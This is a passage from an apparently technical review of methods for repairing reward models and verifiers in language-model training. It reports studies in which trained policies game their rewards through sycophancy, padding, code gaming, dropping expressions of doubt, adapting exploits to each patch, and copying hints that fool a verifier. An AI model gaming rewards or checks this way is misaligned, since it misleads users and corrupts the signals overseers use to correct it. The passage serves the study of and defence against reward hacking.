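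The theorem also assumes that changing a quality never changes a cue, but real edits don't meet this condition. In the paper's illustration, an answer's length changes along with its clarity, so the reward model could learn to reward length from pairs meant to teach clarity. The ties are included to counter this, but like the mismatched answers in *RRM*, they work only for cues that don't depend on the prompt, so they give the reward model little practice at ignoring flattery.

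Crome doesn't list the cues, but the language model's list of qualities plays a similar role. If the language model counts thoroughness as a quality and makes answers more thorough by lengthening them, the training data will favor length. Cues that the language model mistakes for quality are the hardest for this method to remove.

### Reweighting pairs as the reward model changes

*DynaCF* measures how strongly the current reward model relies on surface features and gives less weight to the training pairs where it relies on them most. At each step, the reward model scores plainer versions of the preferred answer, which the method prepares before training, against the rejected answer. If $m$ is the original margin and $m_k$ is the margin with the $k$-th of $K$ plainer versions, the sensitivity and the pair's weight are

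$$s = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}|m-m_k| + \mu\cdot(\text{share of versions with } m_k<0), \qquad w=\max(0.1,\;1-s)$$

The constant $\mu$ sets an extra penalty for versions that reverse the ranking. Suppose the original margin is 1.5 and the margins with two plainer versions are 1.3 and 0.9. The average change is 0.4 and neither version reverses the ranking, so the pair gets a weight of 0.6.

Liu and colleagues tested *DynaCF* on RM-Bench, where superficial cues are least reliable in the Hard part. Accuracy on that part rose from 41.3 to 50.0 percent with a reward model based on Qwen3-4B, and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent with one based on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on the Easy part hardly changed. The gains on the Hard part are clear, but random guessing would be right on 50 percent of pairs, so the smaller model only improved from below chance to chance level.

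The timing of the measurements mattered a lot. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B when the researchers updated the weights more often or less often.

| When the weights are computed | RM-Bench Hard (%) | RM-Bench overall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never (standard training) | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Once, before training | 38.5 | 66.4 |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2 | 67.7 |
| Repeatedly, least often | 44.1 | 70.6 |
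| Throughout training | 50.0 | 73.1 |

Before training, the reward model has not learned which answers people prefer, so its sensitivity to formatting reveals little about the shortcuts it will later learn. Pair weights computed at that stage can suppress useful pairs and leave harmful ones alone. Dense retrievers have a similar problem, so ANCE keeps refreshing its hard negatives during training.

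Liu and colleagues named the cues themselves, although the measurements are automatic. They wrote rules that shorten redundant text, remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition and replace confident or flattering phrases. Additional rules for code include removing verbose comments and unsupported claims of efficiency. The method identifies which pairs depend on these cues, but it cannot detect dependence on a cue that no rule changes. RM-Bench varies the style of answers, so its Hard part probably tests much the same cues as the rules target.

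The rules for mathematics and code don't apply to safety examples, yet adding both sets raised accuracy on RM-Bench's safety questions from 84.9 to 88.7 percent. Reducing reliance on style in one subject may have helped in another, or results may vary by several points between training runs. Repeated runs would show which explanation is right.

Using the plainer answers as hard positives didn't help. Training the reward model to also rank them above the rejected answers lowered the average over three benchmarks from 74.9 to 74.4 percent, or to 73.8 percent with a larger weight on the new pairs. The rules may sometimes remove useful content, which does more harm in a training example than in a measurement.

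### Searching the data for candidate cues

*UNMASK* tries to automate the step of naming a cue. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example. The pipeline then puts each pattern through several checks:

1. It tests whether the pattern is associated with a label, and repeats the test on data it had set aside.
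2. It looks for examples where the pattern points to the wrong label and checks whether the trained model follows the pattern.
3. A language model edits the pattern out of examples while keeping their meaning, and the pipeline measures whether the model's prediction changes.
4. The patterns that pass serve as group labels for an existing repair, such as retraining the last layer on balanced groups.

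The third check matters because a strong association in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. In MNLI, the search selected ten patterns, including three forms of word overlap and negation in the hypothesis. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on a pattern that combines "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of a contradiction are 10 times as high when that pattern is present.

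With these patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4 to 65.0 percent. They also raised the accuracy of a classifier of toxic online comments on its worst group from 59.0 to 71.8 percent. There were 16 groups, each combining a label (toxic or not) with one of eight identities mentioned in the comments. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1 percent using groups that people had labeled. The search had found six of the eight identities by itself, missing only "male" and "female".

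A simpler search based on single words also did well, reaching 68.2 percent after the same statistical checks. When the repair was a product of experts, a plain list of words did better than *UNMASK* (69.3 percent to 66.0 percent). So the more elaborate search helped with one repair but not with another.

The MNLI result is weaker evidence than it seems that a language model can discover cues. Word overlap and negation are among the most widely discussed cues in the field, so the model may propose them because they were described in its training data. A fairer test would use a dataset with cues that nobody has described in print.

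Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the search to RewardBench2, a set of good and bad answers for testing reward models. They found that length and formatting distinguished the answers in one part, markdown headers in another, and an instructive opening line in the mathematics part. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds of one label by 161. Some of these patterns may be legitimate, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. Only the third check could show whether a reward model relies on these patterns in the wrong way, and the researchers didn't run it on a reward model or repair one.

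The search can find only patterns that a short program can detect, which rules out most cues of topic, tone or reasoning. In the part of RewardBench2 about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates passed the statistical tests. The researchers note that this could mean either that there are no surface cues or that no short program can express them. *UNMASK* names the previously unnamed cues it does find, so repairing them has the same limits as repairing any other named cue.

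### Guarantees for hidden variables

Other methods try to separate quality from cues inside the representation, with a mathematical guarantee. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that a small number of hidden variables describe each prompt and response, and that some reflect what people value while others are spurious. If a method can recover the non-spurious variables from the data, a reward model given only those can't use the spurious ones.

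Their first theorem covers a cue that developers can measure, such as length. It defines hidden variables as free of bias if they are statistically independent of the measurement, and shows that these variables can be recovered as a group, provided that the other hidden variables vary enough with the measurement. But if longer answers in the data also tend to be more accurate, accuracy is not independent of length, so the method groups it with the spurious variables.

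The second theorem relies on ratings from several people who are influenced by different things, rather than on a measurement of the cue. Suppose one rater responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and politeness. The method keeps accuracy and clarity, which influence both raters, and discards length and politeness.

For this to work, several conditions must hold:

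- Each rater's score is a linear function of the hidden variables, plus random noise.
- The responses and the raters vary enough to tell the hidden variables apart.
- Every rater responds to all the qualities that matter.
- No spurious variable influences every rater.

The last condition is the most doubtful for reward models. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a cue that influences everyone from a real quality. If all the raters have some preference for confident or well-formatted answers, the method will preserve that preference. Like Crome's theorem, the second theorem covers cues that nobody has named, but only those on which people differ.

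The experiments tested only the first theorem. In one, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to most of the preferred answers in which the user's opinion was correct, and to some rejected answers in which the opinion was wrong. They then varied how often the phrase appeared with the better answer in the test. The lowest accuracy was 63 percent for their method, 47 percent for a standard reward model and 54 percent for an earlier debiasing method. The reward models used BERT representations, so it is still unclear whether the approach works with the much larger models that developers use today.

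A method can also have a theoretical guarantee and still rely on a list of named cues. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) prove a bound on the error of a reward model trained with their method, PRISM. PRISM penalizes correlations between the reward and a set of measured features. A program measures length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Penalizing a correlation with helpfulness is odd, since a good reward model should normally give helpful answers higher scores.

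On RM-Bench, reward's correlations with length, tone and sycophancy were close to zero after this training. Average accuracy was 71.0 percent, compared with 70.1 percent for the next best reward model in the comparison. Ye and colleagues describe the approach as a unified treatment of shortcuts, and it handles several at once. But the penalty applies only to features that someone has decided to measure, and the bound does not cover cues outside that list.

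## What happens when a policy is optimized against the repaired reward?

A fixed benchmark tests a reward model on existing answers. Policy training is a harder test because it changes the answers. Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, so any cue that still raises the score becomes more common, even if nobody has thought to test for it.

Developers usually restrain this process with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. With a reward $R$, the best possible policy is then

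$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the response.

Suppose a reward model repaired against padding still gives 2 extra points for flattery, as in the earlier one-step example, and the starting model flatters in 5 percent of its responses, good and bad alike. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{2/\beta}$. The best policy then flatters in 28 percent of responses if $\beta$ is 1, 74 percent if it is 0.5, and 99 percent if it is 0.25. At the last setting, even a cue with the same bonus that starts in one response in a thousand ends up in about three quarters of them. A benchmark of a few hundred answers might not contain that cue at all.

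### Training an adversary to find bad answers

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues apply this kind of pressure before the real policy training begins. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model (the adversary) to write bad answers that a target reward model scores highly. It treats strong disagreement between the target and a second reward model as a sign of low quality, so nobody has to label the answers as bad.

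1. Train the adversary with reinforcement learning. If the target scores a response above the average for ordinary responses to that prompt, the adversary earns $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, where $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is the second model's score and $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1. Otherwise it earns much less.
2. Keep the responses that beat the average and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
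3. Pair each one with an ordinary response that scored above average, and label the adversary's response as the worse of the two.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and repeat.

Human raters checked 50 of the adversary's results for each of three leading reward models. They confirmed that the higher-scoring answer was the worse one in 100 percent of cases for a 27B-parameter Skywork model, 83 percent for a 70B Nemotron model and 79 percent for a 340B one.

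Each reward model had a different weakness. One rewarded repetition of the prompt, another rewarded gibberish inside a long text, and the third rewarded text without punctuation. Answers that exploited one model seldom worked on another. The researchers found weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. Negatives collected from one reward model may therefore do little to repair another.

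After two rounds of retraining, the same search no longer succeeded. As judged by other models, policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional reward model. The repair raised the RewardBench score only from 83.3 to 84.0 percent, so most of the benefit would not have shown up on a fixed benchmark. The process took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

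Policies did best with about 1,000 added adversarial pairs and worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted to the adversary's answers because they were too similar to one another. Narrow sets of negatives caused a similar problem for the Omni-Judge verifier.

The reward model may still have shortcuts even though the search fails after two rounds, because the search finds only faults on which the two reward models disagree. Its objective steers the adversary away from faults they share. Take $\lambda = 10$ and an average score of 0. A bad answer that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model earns the adversary 21 points, while a bad answer that scores 2 with both earns −18. If both reward models learned from the same preference data to favor flattery, training would teach the adversary to avoid it. A policy trained on the target's score alone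 could still learn to flatter.

### Retrained reward models that policies still exploited

Beigi and colleagues compared policies trained on differently repaired reward models. One repair was Adv-RM. Another retrained the reward model on responses from their hacker, the language model they had trained to exploit the original reward model through sycophancy, excessive length or code gaming. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with helpfulness measured in the sycophancy experiment:

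| Reward used in policy training | Sycophancy (%) | Length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy training | 34.1 | 142 | 3.8 | 44.8 |
| Original reward model | 67.6 | 341 | 56.9 | 79.2 |
| Original, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model | 53.8 | 261 | 43.7 | 70.1 |
| Retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6 | 198 | 36.4 | 72.8 |
| Retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1 | 184 | 32.3 | 70.4 |

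Both repairs reduced all three exploits by more than the penalty alone did, and neither made the policy less helpful than the penalty had. But the policies still exploited the reward models. Code gaming remained more than eight times as common as before policy training. Poor transfer to unseen cues can't explain this, because the last reward model had trained on examples of code gaming.

Retraining did not use all the information in the hacker's responses. Beigi and colleagues also trained a detector on them, and with it code gaming fell to 18.4 percent and sycophancy to 36.4 percent. They attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to faults that its search would miss and that both of its reward models had learned from the same data.

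Adv-RM did not use a list of these three exploits, so its results are the closest in the table to a test on unseen cues. Its adversary may still have found some of the same exploits on its own.

Repeated repairs can also change how a fault appears without removing it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulated rule systems that add a written constraint for each loophole a policy exploits. Over 100 iterations, policies in the drug-patent and credit-card simulations kept the same underlying exploit and adapted it to the wording of each patch. Many of the patches addressed visible expressions in the reward, not the mechanism of the exploit. The parallel with hard negatives is loose because written constraints are not training examples, but negatives that all show one form of an exploit could similarly leave the policy able to use other forms of it.

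### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

The clearest demonstration that fixing one cue can have side effects elsewhere does not involve hard negatives. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the scores of a Skywork reward model, minus a charge for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}}{100}$$

Here $n_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\lambda$ (unrelated to the constant in Adv-RM) sets the size of the penalty. At $\lambda = 8$, a response of 200 tokens loses 16 points. The researchers trained for 600 steps with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value.

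| Measure | No charge | Highest charge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (%) | 56 | 41 |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. The AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance). Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change by a statistically significant amount. Without the charge, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the charge caused the changes in both.

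Lamparth and colleagues argue that the length penalty led the policy to exploit the reward for confidence instead of the reward for length. Expressions of doubt add words, and reward models tend to score them low, so dropping them raises the reward in two ways. This is plausible, but shortening answers might also reduce accuracy directly by leaving the model less room to reason. Confidence also rose only slightly compared with how much accuracy fell. A run that also removed the reward for confidence would show how much of the accuracy loss came from that reward.

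### Six possible outcomes of a repair

To classify such results, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies: $\pi$, the best policy under the original reward, and $\pi'$, the best policy under the repaired one. They measure two changes:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j], \qquad \Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R^\ast] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R^\ast]$$

Optimizing a policy against the repaired reward can change both the true reward $R^\ast$ and the average level of another spurious feature $\phi_j$, such as confidence when the repair targets length. A feature is spurious if it adds no information about the true reward once the other features are known.

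| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length experiment belongs in the bottom right cell if TriviaQA accuracy is used as a proxy for true reward. Contaminated success is the easiest outcome to mistake for a clean repair because the policy improves overall.

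The right-hand column includes changes in either direction. If a repair for length also made the policy less flattering, the result would count as contaminated success or substitution under these definitions, though developers would welcome it as transfer. The sign of each change therefore matters as much as the label.

The outcome can also depend on the data used to design the repair. For example, a length correction estimated from people's ratings of answers may lead to a different outcome than one estimated from a language model's ratings.

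### Why a fixed test cannot always separate them

The central theorem concerns scores that an evaluator can compute on a fixed set of test responses, such as ranking accuracy or the correlation between reward and length. For any $\beta$, there are four starting models that match on every such score but whose optimized policies end in four different cells of the table. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every test response.

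The proof uses an example with three properties, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. The original score is their sum, the repaired score leaves out length, and the true reward is quality alone. The three properties are uncorrelated in the test responses, but in the starting models' own responses, length correlates with the other two to different degrees.

For normally distributed properties with a standard deviation of 1, training moves their averages to $\Sigma w/\beta$, where $w$ holds the score's weights and $\Sigma$ the correlations in the starting model's responses. Rewarding length therefore also brings in whatever tends to accompany length, and removing that reward takes it away again. With $\beta = 1$, the repair has these effects:

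| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Only the starting model differs between rows. The test responses, the two reward functions and the true reward are the same, so the test scores are too. In the third row, confidence falls. If the first correlation were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the label would stay the same.

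This result shows that benchmarks can mislead developers, but not how often they do. It also depends on the test responses coming from a source other than the starting model. If they come from the starting model and $\beta$ is known, an evaluator can reweight them by $\exp(R/\beta)$ to estimate the optimized policy's behavior. That estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy writes responses that the starting model rarely produces, such as those containing the cue found in one response in a thousand.

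A second theorem shows that an evaluator can always identify the right cell if they also measure true reward and every other spurious feature in the responses of both optimized policies. The proof is short because these quantities define the cells. The measurements are hard to get, since nobody has the true reward for open-ended questions or a complete list of spurious features. A policy could still be exploiting a cue missing from the list.

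### Does the theorem cover hard negatives?

The paper defines a repair as any change that lowers the reward model's linear reliance on one named feature in the test data. This reliance is the feature's coefficient in the best linear prediction of the score. The definition is broad enough to include retraining on negatives, but the proof uses only the simplest case, which subtracts the feature from the score.

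But the argument depends only on the reward functions before and after the repair, not on how developers got from one to the other. If retraining on padded negatives turned the first score into the second, the same four outcomes would follow. So fixed tests can't certify a reward model retrained on negatives either. Lamparth and colleagues similarly conclude that when language models are trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, a repair that changes the training loss still needs testing on the policies it produces.

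The side effects of retraining may be quite different, though. Subtracting a feature leaves the other weights alone, while training on a good answer and a padded bad one also raises the weight on quality. In the earlier example, one step changed the weights on quality, padding and flattery from 1.00, 2.00 and 2.00 to 1.73, 1.27 and 2.00. Now treat the three as continuous properties with a standard deviation of 1, set $\beta$ to 1, and suppose that padding and flattery have a correlation of −0.3 in the starting model's responses while quality is unrelated to both. The optimized policies would then have these averages, measured in standard deviations above the starting model:

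| Reward | Quality | Padding | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Points for padding reduced to 1.27, nothing else changed | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.62 |
| Retrained on the padded negative | 1.73 | 0.67 | 1.62 |

Flattery increases by the same amount in both cases, although its weight never changes. Retraining also improves quality, which makes it a contaminated success, while the direct reduction is a neutral substitution. Hard negatives can therefore make a policy both better overall and more flattering. With a real reward model, the result for flattery could be better or worse, because retraining can also change the weight on flattery when the model represents the two cues in overlapping directions.

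Retraining can also change the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings and benchmark accuracies unchanged, but it affects the policy in the same way as halving $\beta$. In the flattery example at the start of this section, doubling raises the figure from 74 to 99 percent. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as margins widen, so the scale could easily grow during a repair. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the scale before and after the repair, and testing with at least two starting models from different families.

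### What published repairs measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none had enough evidence to certify a successful mitigation. True reward fell in at least one setting for five of the repairs, though for two of those the fall appeared only in the review's new tests. For another 12, the papers reported an improvement in the policy's responses but did not measure a stated set of other spurious features, so substitution could have gone unnoticed. For the remaining 13, the papers did not measure true reward in the policy's responses. None of the papers measured the policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the length experiment.

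The review includes repairs to training data, which are closer to hard negative training than a length penalty is. Two of the works balanced their data for length. The results fit overcorrection and harmful substitution equally well, because nobody measured features other than length.

One of the new tests shows that a repair which removes a bias on average can still fail in use. A published calibration method fits a curve to the relationship between reward and length and subtracts it from the reward. Over all responses to the AlpacaEval prompts, it lowered the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But policy optimization and best-of-n selection compare responses to the same prompt. In those comparisons, the four newer reward models favored shorter responses after calibration, and in three of them this preference was stronger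 than the original length bias. When one of the models was used to select solutions to grade-school math problems, the calibration lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

A high benchmark score does not reliably predict that a reward model will train a good policy. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

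### Better policies from broad adversarial training

Tamber and colleagues provide the best evidence that broad negative training helps a policy. Their combined method improved resistance to every family of manipulation included in training, but did much less against the one left out. It also produced better policies. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of three reward models, one ordinary and two adversarially trained, then had Gemini 3 Flash compare the resulting policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, showing it each pair of answers in both orders.

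| Comparison | $\beta$ | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) | Mean preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model against no policy training | 0.01 | 55.5 | 5.3 | 39.2 | +0.29 |
| Ordinary reward model against no policy training | 0.02 | 52.5 | 7.3 | 40.3 | +0.21 |
| Medium adversarial training against ordinary reward model | 0.01 | 46.3 | 11.1 | 42.6 | +0.07 |
| Medium adversarial training against ordinary reward model | 0.02 | 46.1 | 14.0 | 39.9 | +0.10 |

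The advantage over the ordinary reward model is small but statistically significant at both settings. Stronger adversarial training gave the same margins, +0.07 and +0.10. The policies trained on the repaired reward models also tended to stay closer to the starting model, which fits the idea that they found fewer exploits. The researchers put every reward model's scores on a common scale before training, so a change of scale probably doesn't explain the result.

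The strongest version also shows the limits of fixed tests. Its loss on held-out preference pairs was worse than the ordinary reward model's, but policies optimized against it were better than those optimized against the ordinary model and about as good as those from the medium version.

If the judge's preferences track true quality, these results rule out harmful substitution and overcorrection as the overall outcome, but they don't show whether the improvement was clean or contaminated. To monitor reward hacking, Tamber and colleagues recorded average reward and distance from the starting model, and neither measure shows whether a policy became more confident or more flattering. A language model judge may also share some of the reward model's style preferences.

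The length penalty subtracts points from every answer for one feature, its length, whether or not that length is useful. Adversarial training penalizes a reward model only when it scores an altered answer above the original, and it covers several kinds of alteration at once. These differences could explain why the length penalty lowered accuracy while adversarial training improved the policy, although nobody has compared the two in the same experiment.

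### When verifier errors grow during training

The same problem arises with verifiers, where the reward is simply acceptance or rejection. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when accepted errors become more common as a policy trains. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Under idealized training with exact gradients, $q$ rises exactly when the following sum is positive:

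$$(\bar s_G - \bar s_N)^\top(\bar s_H - \bar s_G) \;+\; q\,\|\bar s_G - \bar s_H\|^2$$

The vectors $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ are the directions in the policy's parameter space that make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more likely, respectively. The first term is positive if learning to favor correct responses over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so accepted errors that are already common tend to become more common.

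In the simplest case, a policy has three possible responses, one of each kind, and a separate parameter for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is $2q$, so the share of errors grows only if it starts above one half. In a language model, the responses share parameters, and the threshold can be lower. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness improved steadily when errors started at 10 percent of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they started at 30 percent, and fell throughout when they started at 50 percent.

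A repair that lowers a verifier's false positive rate could therefore matter more in training than on a benchmark, if it brings the share of errors below the point where training amplifies them. For the same reason, training can turn a modest weakness that survives the repair into a large one.

Moya and colleagues also proved that a record of prompts, responses, verdicts and model parameters isn't enough to tell whether the verifier accepted any wrong responses, because the record would look the same if every accepted response were right. The proof assumes no other knowledge of what a correct answer looks like. In practice, people can read the responses and easily catch a policy that writes only a heading, as in the failed run with the 72B verifier. Errors that look like real solutions are a more serious problem.

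One experiment tested the theory on a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, using a digit-replacement task and a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those digits. The model was first trained on a mixture of correct responses, wrong responses that the verifier accepted, and responses that it rejected, so it had already learned to exploit the verifier before reinforcement learning began. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

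They leave the verifier unchanged, audit some accepted responses for true correctness, and adjust each policy update to make the errors they find less likely. Correctness reached 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted response and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter. Like hard negatives, the errors found in these audits are wrong answers that the current reward accepts. But they come from the policy as it trains, so they can include exploits that did not exist when developers last repaired the verifier. Auditing a quarter was probably enough here because copying the hint was the main exploit, and each audited copy was informative about the rest. If a policy had several unrelated exploits, the audits would need to catch each of them.
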